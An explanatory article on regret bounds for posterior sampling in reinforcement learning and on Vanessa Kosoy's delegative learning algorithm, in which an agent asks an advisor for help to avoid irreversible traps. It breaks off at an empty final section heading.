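# Posterior sampling regret bounds and their use in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment research

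## Regret, priors and irreversible mistakes: the background

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is an algorithm for acting well in an environment whose rules are unknown at the start. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment and draws one model from it at random. It acts for a while as would be best if that model were true, then updates the distribution based on what happened and draws again. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for PSRL, which is a limit on how much reward the algorithm loses while it learns. From 2017 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), adapted PSRL to environments in which some mistakes are permanent. She also made regret bounds a central tool of a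 wider research programme. Much of both bodies of work depends on the exact definition of regret.

### The agent and its environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for every possible transition, and rewards, typically scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

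A small MDP called the Chain illustrates the terms. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) uses it as a test problem. The Chain has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and gives no reward until the agent reaches the fifth state, where repeating the action gives a reward of 10 each time. The other action gives a reward of 2 immediately and sends the agent back to the first state. With probability 0.2 the agent slips, and its action has the effect of the other one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go forward". The value of a policy at a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there by following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest value at every state. In the Chain, the optimal policy is to always go forward, which collects an average total reward of 3,677 over 1,000 steps. An agent that settles for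 the immediate rewards of 2 collects about 1,600.

An agent that knew the MDP could compute the optimal policy. In the learning problem, it knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and often not the rewards. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over MDPs, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on observations. The updated distribution is called the posterior. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with actions that either succeed or fail, each at an unknown rate. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the posterior is concentrated near 0.6 after 600 successes in 1,000 trials, but spread widely around 0.4 after 2 successes in 5 trials. The Bayesian results in this field generally assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses in the prior.

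### Regret

Regret measures the reward a learner loses by not knowing the environment in advance. Over T steps, it is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the learner's expected total reward, where both start from the same state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this measure, which covers the whole period of learning, with work that evaluates only the learned policy and ignores the reward lost during exploration.

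A learner that keeps making the same mistake loses a constant amount c per step, so its regret after T steps is cT. If regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. With a regret of √T, for example, the learner has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 units after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. This is why Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed sublinear regret on it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, likewise uses sublinear growth to formalise the statement that "the agent learns the environment".

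Regret is measured for one learner in one environment. To judge the learner on a whole class of environments, one can take an average or a maximum. Bayesian regret is the average over environments drawn from the prior. Worst-case regret, also known as frequentist regret, is the largest regret in any environment of the class. Regret is never negative, because no learner can beat, in expectation, the best policy for the true environment. If N environments have equal prior weight, the worst-case regret is therefore at most N times the Bayesian regret, and Kosoy uses this step to pass from one to the other. For a fixed finite class, the choice between them affects only the size of the bound. For an infinite class, the step gives no useful bound, and Bayesian regret can be small while worst-case regret is large.

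Osband and colleagues regard Bayesian regret as a natural measure, though they grant that worst-case bounds are more common in the literature. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her programme, Kosoy argues for guarantees that hold in each environment. In her view, to have learned a fact is to behave optimally given that fact, so an agent that learns which hypothesis is true must converge to the best behaviour for that hypothesis. She adds that people observe only one universe, and that good average performance over many possible universes does not explain why an algorithm should do well in this one.

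### Discounting and normalisation

The definition above counts every step equally and stops at T. Kosoy's theorems instead discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward at step k. The weights add up to n = 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the planning horizon in steps and replaces T. Kosoy then multiplies the total by 1−γ to keep it between 0 and 1. Regret on this scale is called normalised regret.

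Total regret is normalised regret multiplied by the horizon n, where n = 1/(1−γ). A normalised regret of order (1−γ)^(1/4), or n^(−1/4), therefore gives a total regret of order n^(3/4). A normalised regret of order (1−γ)^(1/2) gives a total of order n^(1/2), the square-root growth of many undiscounted bounds. At γ = 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, the first rate then gives a normalised regret of 0.1 and a total of 1,000, while the second gives a normalised regret of 0.01 and a total of 100. Total regret is sublinear in n exactly when normalised regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

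The limit as γ approaches 1 is essential. With γ fixed, as Jaksch and colleagues point out, only a finite number of steps matter, so the learner has no long run in which to improve. Kosoy takes this limit and allows a different policy for each value of γ. Anyone running her 2019 algorithm must therefore choose the horizon first and set the parameters to match.

### Traps

There are some classes of environments that no agent can learn. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover lost long-term value. To make this precise, Kosoy considers the highest normalised value that the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s, in the limit as γ approaches 1. In this limit, a delay of fifty steps does not reduce the value, because fifty steps are a vanishing share of the horizon. If an action's value is still lower than that of the best alternative, the loss is permanent and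 the action leads into a trap. A state without an exit is therefore not a trap if the agent can obtain as much value there as anywhere else within reach.

Kosoy's example of an unlearnable class needs only two environments. In the first, action a gives reward 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b moves it permanently to a second state where the reward is always 0. In the second environment, a and b swap roles. The agent starts in the same state in both and has observed nothing, so it chooses a as its first action with the same probability p in both. In the first environment, it chooses b with probability 1−p and gets no reward from then on, while the best policy gets a total reward of T over T steps. Its regret there is therefore at least (1−p)T. In the second environment, its regret is at least pT by the same argument. The two regrets add up to at least T, so at least one of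 them is at least T/2, which is linear in T. Similarly, normalised regret with discount factor γ is at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, however close γ is to 1.

The argument holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power, can randomize and knows T in advance. If the prior gives the second environment a probability q below one half, the learner does best to choose a. Its Bayesian regret, which averages over the prior, is then qT. This is smaller than T/2 but still linear in T. A single action shows which environment the learner is in, but only after the loss can no longer be avoided. If the second state had a way back to the first, the learner could try an action, discover the mistake, return, and lose only a reward or two over its whole future.

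Some performance measures do not count such a loss. Leike and colleagues proved that a form of posterior sampling converges, on average, to optimal value in every environment of any countable class, traps included. Their criterion compares the learner's future with the best future available from its present position. Once the agent is in the trap, that best future is also worth 0, so the difference is 0. Their separate regret theorem assumes that the environment allows recovery, an assumption they call unavoidable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the stricter comparison, with a mentor in place of the best policy. The mentor and the agent run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a state called Heaven while the agent reaches one called Hell, the agent's regret is T−1.

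Kosoy identifies two standard ways to obtain regret bounds despite the problem of traps. The first is to assume that there are no traps. Jaksch and colleagues do this by assuming that the MDP has a finite diameter D, which means that, with the right policy, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The agent can then recover from an exploratory mistake in at most about D steps on average. In the two-environment example, D is infinite, so a bound proportional to D guarantees nothing.

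The second way is to divide time into episodes of τ steps. In one version, the state returns to the start after each episode. A learner in the example then loses at most τ, the reward of a single episode, and acts correctly from the next one on. In another version, nothing resets, but the comparison restarts each episode from wherever the learner is, so falling into a trap counts against the learner only in that episode. Dividing time this way is reasonable for a game that one can restart. Kosoy objects that it is unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery when no simulation is faithful enough to train in. As late as 2024, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* found very little theory for agents that get one attempt in an environment with irreversible actions. Kosoy's own solution, from 2017, was to let the agent hand some decisions to an advisor.

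### Exploration before 2013

Where recovery is possible, the learner's problem is how much to experiment. A greedy learner always takes the action with the best estimate and can keep repeating a poor one. Occasional random actions prevent this, but they waste trials on options that the evidence has already ruled out. In 1933, W. R. Thompson proposed choosing each action with the probability that it is best. According to *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), his problem was to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. To apply this rule, the learner draws a success rate for each action from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw.

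In the example from Russo and colleagues, one action has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third 2 times in 5. Thompson's rule picks the first with probability about 0.82 and the third with probability about 0.18. It practically never picks the second, which has almost no chance of being the best. The academic literature largely ignored the rule for decades, and theory came late even for bandits, problems in which the agent chooses among actions but has no changing state to track. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) gave the first proof that the rule's regret grows only logarithmically with T. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) then proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal for success-or-failure rewards, a question that had been open since 1933.

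Strens had meanwhile extended the idea to MDPs. At the start of each trial, his method draws a complete MDP from the posterior, computes its optimal policy and follows that policy until the trial ends. Strens argued against drawing a new hypothesis at every step, because an agent that keeps one for a while explores more coherently. This seems to have helped in the Chain, where the large reward appears only after several forward moves in a row. The method earned an average of 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps, compared with 2,855 for a planner with a hand-made exploration rule and 1,594 for a version of Q-learning, a common method that doesn't model the environment. In a larger maze, the hand-made rule was well ahead at first (1,508 to 750), but by the eighth phase Strens's method was slightly but significantly ahead (1,864 to 1,856). Strens asserted that the method always converges to the optimal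 policy but gave neither a proof nor a rate, and Osband and colleagues describe its role in that paper as mainly heuristic.

The algorithms that did have guarantees for MDPs relied almost entirely on optimism. Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2 considers all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. The agent either does well or visits the states it was wrong about, and the new data then shrink the plausible set. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T) on some MDP, so the upper bound's growth in T is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But the Chain has five states, two actions and a diameter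 of about 7, and even with its rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per step only after several billion steps.

Until 2013, posterior sampling in MDPs had no regret bound of this kind, not even a loose one. Kolter and Ng had written of Bayesian methods that "little is known about these algorithms from a theoretical perspective", a remark Osband and colleagues quote in their 2013 paper. That paper proves a regret bound for Strens's simple procedure in episodic tasks. Like UCRL2's, the bound grows as √T up to logarithmic factors.

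## The 2013 theorem for posterior sampling and its later improvements

### The algorithm and the theorem

PSRL starts from a prior over MDPs that share the same states and actions, and divides time into episodes of τ steps. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It samples one MDP from the current posterior.
2. It computes an optimal policy for that MDP.
3. It follows this policy for all τ steps.
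4. It updates the posterior with the rewards and transitions it has observed.

A common prior for the transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. For each state and action, the posterior has one parameter per possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the parameter for the state that came next. If the agent has rarely tried an action in some state, these parameters are small and the sampled probabilities vary a lot between episodes, so occasionally a sample makes the action look good enough to try. After many visits the samples hardly vary, and exploration fades. To plan, the algorithm only has to solve one known MDP, which it can do by working backwards from the last step of the episode.

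Osband and colleagues proved that with S states and A actions, the Bayesian regret of PSRL over T steps is O(τS√(AT log(SAT))), meaning at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The theorem holds for every prior, including priors under which experience in one state is informative about another. It makes these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent knows the states, the actions and τ.
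- After each episode the state resets to a fresh draw from a fixed starting distribution, so traps do no lasting damage.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The true MDP is a draw from the same prior that the algorithm uses.
- The algorithm samples from the exact posterior and solves the sampled MDP exactly.

The fourth assumption is stronger than realizability. It also requires the prior's probabilities to be the right ones, because the theorem averages regret with those weights. The last assumption fails in most large problems. In *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023) call it infeasible to find an optimal policy for a sampled model when there are too many states to list. Their version of PSRL, which plays Atari video games, approximates both the posterior and the policy with neural networks, so the theorem does not cover it.

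### The proof

The regret of an episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of PSRL's policy, both in the true MDP. The first value is hard to work with because neither the best policy nor its value is known. But given everything the agent has observed so far, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same probability distribution. Any quantity computed from an MDP, including the optimal value, therefore has the same expected value for both.

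Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.7 to an MDP with optimal value 10 and probability 0.3 to one with optimal value 20. The true MDP and the one PSRL samples then both have an expected optimal value of 13. They differ with probability 0.42, but the resulting errors cancel on average. The proof can therefore replace the unknown optimal value with that of the sampled MDP. Expected regret then equals the average amount by which the sampled MDP overestimates the value of PSRL's policy. At this step, UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, needs a stronger guarantee that its chosen model is, with high probability, at least as favourable as the true one.

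The next step splits this overestimate into one error per time step. At each state the agent visits, one can predict the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, using either the sampled or the true rewards and transition probabilities. Both predictions use next-state values from the sampled MDP. The difference between them is called the Bellman error, and the expected overestimate for an episode is the expected sum of its τ Bellman errors. This sum includes only the states and actions on the agent's actual path, which are the ones it collects data on.

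To bound the Bellman errors, Osband and colleagues define a confidence set for each episode. It contains every MDP whose transition probabilities and mean rewards lie within a distance β of the observed averages. For a state and action that the agent has tried N times, β = √(14S log(2SAmt)/N), where m is the number of episodes and t is the time at which the current episode starts. The true MDP falls outside the set with probability at most 1/m. The set depends only on past observations, so the sampled MDP falls outside it with the same probability. Each such failure adds at most τ to the regret, and their expected total is at most 2τ. If both MDPs are inside the set, each Bellman error is at most of order τβ, because the value of the next state lies between 0 and τ.

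The remaining step is to sum β over the agent's T steps. As the agent returns to the same state and action, β shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. Over n visits, these terms add up to at most 2√n. The total over all SA state-action pairs is largest when the agent divides its T steps evenly among them, which gives 2√(SAT). Multiplying by τ for the range of values and by the √S in β gives τS√(AT), and the remaining factor comes from the logarithm in β.

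UCRL2 computes confidence sets and explores more than necessary if they are too wide. PSRL uses confidence sets only in its regret proof, so wide sets weaken the theorem without changing the agent's behaviour. Osband and Van Roy (2017) generalised this in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* If an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound with a proof of this form, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound, even if nobody has yet discovered the algorithm or it would take too much computation to run.

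### From Bayesian to worst-case regret

The step from Bayesian to worst-case regret for N equally likely environments also works for a class of MDPs with prior probability p. The average regret over the class is at most 1/p times the Bayesian regret, so the bound for a class with a prior probability of 1% is 100 times larger. The bound still grows at the same rate in T, so Osband and colleagues conclude that PSRL's regret grows at a rate close to √T as long as the true MDP "is not impossible under the prior". If the class contains only one MDP, the bound applies to the regret in that MDP.

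However, the usual priors are continuous, including the ones in their own experiments. A continuous prior gives every individual MDP a probability of zero, so dividing by that probability yields no bound. One can apply the argument to a small neighbourhood of the MDP instead, but this only bounds the average regret over the neighbourhood, and the factor 1/p grows without limit as the neighbourhood shrinks. Under such a prior, PSRL could have linear regret on one particular MDP without affecting its Bayesian regret. Osband and Van Roy therefore describe the link as a partial converse that does not hold in general. In October 2026, Boone, Kone and colleagues wrote in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* that no worst-case regret bound was yet known for PSRL in its original form.

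### Simulations and the size of the bound

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a standard test problem, and on randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions. RiverSwim has six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and leads to a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger, so the best policy is to keep trying to swim right. The table shows the total regret over 10,000 steps, with 20 simulations per environment.

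| Environment | Reset every 20 steps | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RiverSwim | Yes | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim | No | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs | Yes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs | No | 7,300 | 113,000 |

PSRL outperformed UCRL2 in all four comparisons, by factors of about 6 to 34, but none of the comparisons meets all the theorem's assumptions. In the runs without resets, PSRL drew a new MDP whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair had doubled, a rule taken from UCRL2. RiverSwim was a fixed problem rather than a draw from the prior. The random MDPs were drawn from the prior, but that prior allowed rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, which is how UCRL2 could lose 59,200 units of reward in 10,000 steps. The results are evidence that PSRL works well in small problems, including when its prior is wrong, but they do not test the bound.

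The bound is useful for its growth rate, but it is too loose to be informative for runs of this length. The appendix of the 2013 paper gives it with an explicit constant, as τS√(30AT log(SAT)). For RiverSwim, with S = 6, A = 2, τ = 20 and T = 10,000, this is about 318,000. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 steps cannot exceed 10,000, and PSRL's was 68.8. The bound falls below the trivial limit T only after roughly 16 million steps, or about 800,000 episodes.

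### Sharper Bayesian bounds

One factor of √S in the 2013 bound comes from β, which limits the error in the whole distribution over next states. The Bellman error depends only on the average value of the next state, a single number that takes less data to estimate. In 2017 Osband and Van Roy used this to prove a bound of τ√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. They had to assume that the prior over transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, independent for each state and action. With their explicit constant, the bound for RiverSwim is still about 251,000, since a saving of √S is small with only six states.

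Osband and Van Roy also conjectured that the true rate is √(τSAT). Their proof allows for an error of order τ at every step of an episode, but an agent that has just landed in a bad state can lose little more reward in that episode, so large errors should not occur at every step. They tested the idea on chains of N states with episodes of N steps, where the agent earns reward only by going right at every step. If the conjecture is right, the number of episodes that PSRL needs should grow as N³, while UCRL2's own bound gives N⁵. The measured growth matched both predictions closely for chains of up to 100 states. PSRL also found the optimal policy in every run, although these chains were deliberately hard and were not drawn from its prior. This is some evidence that a worst-case bound for unmodified PSRL exists, at least for a sufficiently diffuse prior.

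In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved the conjectured rate for rewards between 0 and 1, without assuming anything about the form of the prior (*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*). Up to logarithmic factors, PSRL's Bayesian regret is √(τSAT) plus a term that hardly grows with T. If the rules of the environment can change between steps within an episode, the rate is τ√(SAT). Both rates are minimax-optimal, meaning no algorithm can guarantee a better one for all priors, though some priors allow lower regret.

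Earlier proofs could not treat the sampled values as fixed when estimating their average, because those values come from the same draw as the sampled transition probabilities. Goo and Hong instead compare both the sampled and the true probabilities with the observed transition frequencies, using each MDP's own optimal values. For any given MDP those values are fixed numbers, so this comparison adds no extra factor of √S. It leaves a term containing the difference between the sampled and the true values. That term has an extra factor of √S, but it shrinks as the errors and the regret shrink, so it affects only the slow-growing part of the bound. The proof also removes a factor of √τ by using the fact that the variances of the next state's value add up to order τ² over an episode, whereas bounding each step separately would give τ³.

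Without constants and logarithms, the leading terms for RiverSwim after 10,000 steps are about 17,000 for the 2013 bound, 6,900 for the 2017 bound and 1,550 for the 2026 bound. The 2026 bound also has a slow-growing part of order SAτ(S+τ), which is 6,240 for RiverSwim. The leading term exceeds this part only after roughly 160,000 steps. The 2026 theorem settles the long-run growth rate of PSRL's Bayesian regret, but it still explains little of PSRL's performance in short experiments.

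### Worst-case guarantees for modified versions

The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a Bayesian bound allows PSRL to learn slowly on some individual MDPs, and that later algorithms address this by adding optimism. The most direct example is OPSRL, from *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022), which widens the posterior, draws several candidate sets of transition probabilities for each state and action, and plans with the most favourable ones. Extra draws help because a single draw is optimistic only some of the time. If each draw had a 10% chance of being optimistic, 100 draws would all fail with a probability of about 0.00003, so the number of draws needs to grow only logarithmically. With high probability, OPSRL's regret is at most τ√(SAT) in every MDP, up to logarithmic factors,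 which matches the lower bound for environments whose rules may vary within an episode.

Boone and colleagues modify PSRL differently. Their algorithm samples one MDP per episode and checks whether its optimal policy is also optimal according to the observed averages. If so, the agent follows that policy for the episode. Otherwise it follows a separate exploration policy chosen in advance. In any fixed MDP with a unique optimal policy, regret grows in proportion to log K over K episodes. Between 10,000 and a million episodes, √K grows tenfold, while log K grows by half. The constant multiplying log K depends on the MDP and equals the reward lost in an exploration episode divided by the information that the episode yields about the alternative MDP that is hardest to rule out. It can be very large when two MDPs with different best policies look almost alike. The result is about long-run regret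 in one environment and gives no uniform bound over a class.

Other versions don't use a model of the environment. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025), the agent keeps a normal distribution for the long-term value of each action in each state, draws a value for each available action, and takes the action with the highest draw. Its worst-case regret is at most τ²√(SAT) up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of τ above the lower bound. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) covers problems with far too many states to count, provided that a suitable class of value functions is available. Its prior favours functions that assign a high value to the starting state, which builds in the optimism that a worst-case bound seems to require. The theorem concerns how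 much data the method needs. It leaves open how much computation the method needs, because Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to sample from the posterior.

### Learning without resets

All the bounds so far rely on episodes of fixed length, and the learner and the best policy start each episode from the same state. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, explain that the analysis is harder without these resets because the best policy's path over T steps can be completely different from the learner's. Their algorithm keeps its policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. It then draws many sets of transition probabilities for each pair and plans as if the agent could choose among them. They proved a worst-case bound that grows as D√T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on S and A, where D is the diameter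 of the MDP. As with UCRL2, the bound is informative only if D is finite. According to *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025), problems without episodes generally need a structural assumption of this kind.

*OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, November 2026) adapted optimistic posterior sampling to tasks that end only when the agent reaches a goal, however long that takes. The agent incurs a cost at each step, and B is an upper bound on the expected cost of reaching the goal under the best policy. With high probability, regret over K attempts is at most B√(SAK) + BS²A, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound and improves on an earlier version of PSRL for the same problem by a factor of √S. The agent starts each attempt from the same state, but it has to reach the goal before the next attempt can begin.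 Xu and colleagues therefore assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, so no action can permanently cut the agent off from the goal.

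## Learning to avoid traps by asking an advisor, from 2017

### Measuring regret from the first step

Episodic regret leaves out most of the reward lost to a trap, even if the environment never resets and only the comparison restarts. In the earlier example, the safe action and the fatal one are swapped between two environments. With T = 10,000 and τ = 20, a learner that picks the wrong action at the first step has a regret of 20 in the first episode and 0 in each of the other 499, because the policy it is compared with also starts those episodes in the trap. The best policy, run from the start, would have earned 10,000 more.

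Kosoy objects that a learner can enter traps and still have sublinear regret on this measure. She says that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Her own measure compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, without resets, so the agent needs some knowledge that doesn't come from trial and error.

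She argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so she lets the agent get it from an advisor while it learns. In 1997, Clouse had studied agents that ask for help, but Kosoy knew of no regret bound for such a setting before hers.

### From a nearly rational advisor to a sane one

Kosoy's first version, from 2017, was *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (DIRL). At any step, the agent can delegate by letting the advisor choose the action and observing the choice. The agent sees no rewards, so it also has to learn from the advisor which outcomes are good. The theorem covers environments far more general than MDPs, but it requires strong assumptions about the advisor. The advisor may act partly at random, as long as the probability of an action falls steeply with the long-term value it loses. A parameter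 β measures this steepness and must grow faster than n^(2/3), where n is the planning horizon.

Alex Appel explained this exponent in a comment. The agent acts on its own when some action has an expected loss of normalised value below n^(−1/3)/β, and delegates otherwise. Over n steps, its own actions lose about n^(2/3)/β. It also delegates about n^(2/3) times, losing about 1/β each time, which adds up to the same amount. The total loss goes to zero only if β grows faster than n^(2/3).

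In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, one gives no reward and one gives a reward of 1. The advisor may choose almost evenly between the two harmless actions, so on its own it might collect only about half the possible reward. Over a horizon of n steps, the agent watches the advisor about n^(2/3) times, then repeats the advisor's most frequent action and earns nearly all the possible reward. But the advisor's probability of taking the trap action must shrink faster than e^(−n^(2/3)), which is e^(−10,000) for a million steps. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistically strong.

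Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (October 2017) replaced that condition with a much weaker one. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent observes rewards and the environment is a finite MDP. The advisor only has to be ε-sane, meaning that it never takes an action that loses long-term value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above ε. (The 2017 version accepts a nearly optimal action.) With ε = 0.1, the advisor can spend almost 90% of its time on harmless but useless actions. The bound on total regret is of order n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for DIRL. Kosoy's 2019 paper keeps this rate and shows how the bound depends on the other quantities.

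### The 2019 algorithm

The algorithm is PSRL with a rule for delegating. It starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which specifies the transition probabilities of the environment and the behaviour of the advisor. The agent knows the reward in each state. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Every τ steps, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it picks an action that is optimal under the sampled hypothesis.
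3. If the advisor has a nonzero probability of taking this action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

If the agent discards the sampled hypothesis in the middle of an episode, then for the rest of that episode it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates if no action passes.

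The test keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis remains, because every action that passes is then one the real advisor might take, and a sane advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The agent can take such an action without having seen the advisor take it in that state.

In the two-environment example, plain PSRL samples the wrong environment with probability one half, takes the fatal action at the first step and loses everything. Kosoy's agent may also sample the wrong environment, but it then delegates, because a sane advisor in the other environment would never take the action the agent is considering. The advisor takes the safe action, which has probability zero under the wrong hypothesis. Only the true hypothesis remains, so the agent never needs to delegate again, and its regret is zero.

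The example also answers an objection from Michael Cohen, who commented that the October 2017 result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He pointed to a proof step that assumes the agent can reach every state from the initial one. The example's MDP meets this assumption without being ergodic, because the agent can reach both states from the initial one but can't return from the trap.

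### The bound and its four error terms

Kosoy's Theorem 1 holds when the true pair of environment and advisor is among the N hypotheses, the advisor is ε-sane under each of them, and γ is close enough to 1. The normalised Bayesian regret is then at most a constant C times the sum of four terms. In the table, A is the number of actions, and t̄ is roughly how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses.

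| Error term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent discards the true hypothesis |
| t̄/τ | Episodes end in a worse but recoverable position |
| √((1−γ)τ ln N / η) | The agent follows wrong hypotheses |
| (1−γ)τ (ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) | Delegations interrupt episodes |

A larger η makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, while a smaller one increases the last two terms. Longer episodes spread the loss from recoverable mistakes over more steps, but the agent then follows each wrong hypothesis for longer. If η is of order (1−γ)^(1/4) and τ of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are of order (1−γ)^(1/4). In the last term, for example, the factor 1−γ contributes an exponent of 1, τ contributes −1/4 and 1/η² contributes −1/2, which add up to 1/4. No other exponents give a better bound, because reducing both of the first two terms would increase the last one.

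The number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), or n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10⁸ steps gives 100 delegations and a total regret of a million. The limit on delegations matters because an agent that always delegated would be safe but might never perform well. For example, if all actions are harmless, even an advisor that acts completely at random can be ε-sane, and its normalised regret does not shrink as the horizon grows.

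The term ηN represents a remaining risk of disaster, since an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis can enter a trap. In the discussion of DIRL, a commenter objected that if the probability of entering a trap is p > 0, regret is at least of order pT, which is linear in T. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy, but that her agent has a different policy for each horizon, and p falls as the horizon grows. If p = n^(−1/4) for horizon n, the expected loss is about n^(3/4), which is sublinear. The reply is correct, but an agent built for a particular horizon still risks entering a trap, with a probability of 1% at n = 10⁸ in this example.

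### Why information limits the losses

The proof uses the agent's initial uncertainty to limit delegation and regret. With N equally likely hypotheses, the entropy of the agent's beliefs is ln N, so the agent can gain at most that much information about which one is true. Kosoy shows that the agent gains some of this information from every delegation and every episode with regret.

When the agent delegates because an action fails the test, the advisor would never take that action under some remaining hypothesis, but takes it with probability above ε under the sampled one. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, because the agent discards any that fall below it. The advisor's choice helps to tell them apart and yields information of at least order ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). In the two-environment example, the agent can gain at most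 ln 2 of information in total, and a single delegation provides all of it.

The proof bounds the regret from delegations by counting every episode that contains one as a complete loss. It also has to cover the case where the agent samples the true hypothesis. This may have a probability of only η, so the fourth term contains 1/η² instead of 1/η.

Suppose that in some episode the agent earns Δ less per step, on average, than if it had sampled the true hypothesis. The rewards must depend on which hypothesis is true, so observing them gives information about it. Kosoy proves that this information is at least 2ηΔ². Her proof uses the fact behind the 2013 theorem, that the sampled and the true hypothesis have the same distribution given the data. There are about n/τ episodes within the horizon, and together they yield at most ln N of information, so the average of Δ² is at most τ ln N/(2ηn). The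 average of Δ is at most the square root of this, which gives the third term in the table.

Russo and Van Roy had used this method for bandits in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). Their information ratio is the squared expected regret of a step divided by the information gained about which action is best. If the average ratio is at most Γ and H is the initial entropy of the best action, regret over T steps is at most √(ΓHT). This bound holds for any algorithm, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) notes. When the expected reward is a linear function of d unknown parameters, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most √(dHT/2). Regret is therefore close to zero if the prior makes one action almost certain to be the best. In Kosoy's proof, episodes take the place of steps, the true hypothesis takes the place of the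 best action, and the ratio is at most 1/(2η). Kosoy acknowledges in her 2019 paper that the analysis is similar to Russo and Van Roy's.

Discarding hypotheses complicates the argument, because the agent's beliefs then no longer match the true posterior. Kosoy therefore analyses an imaginary version of the problem in which the agent learns the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis's probability falls below η. The real agent differs from the imaginary one only if it discards the true hypothesis. It can discard at most N−1 hypotheses, and each time the chance of losing the true one is at most η, which gives the term ηN.

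### The size of the bound

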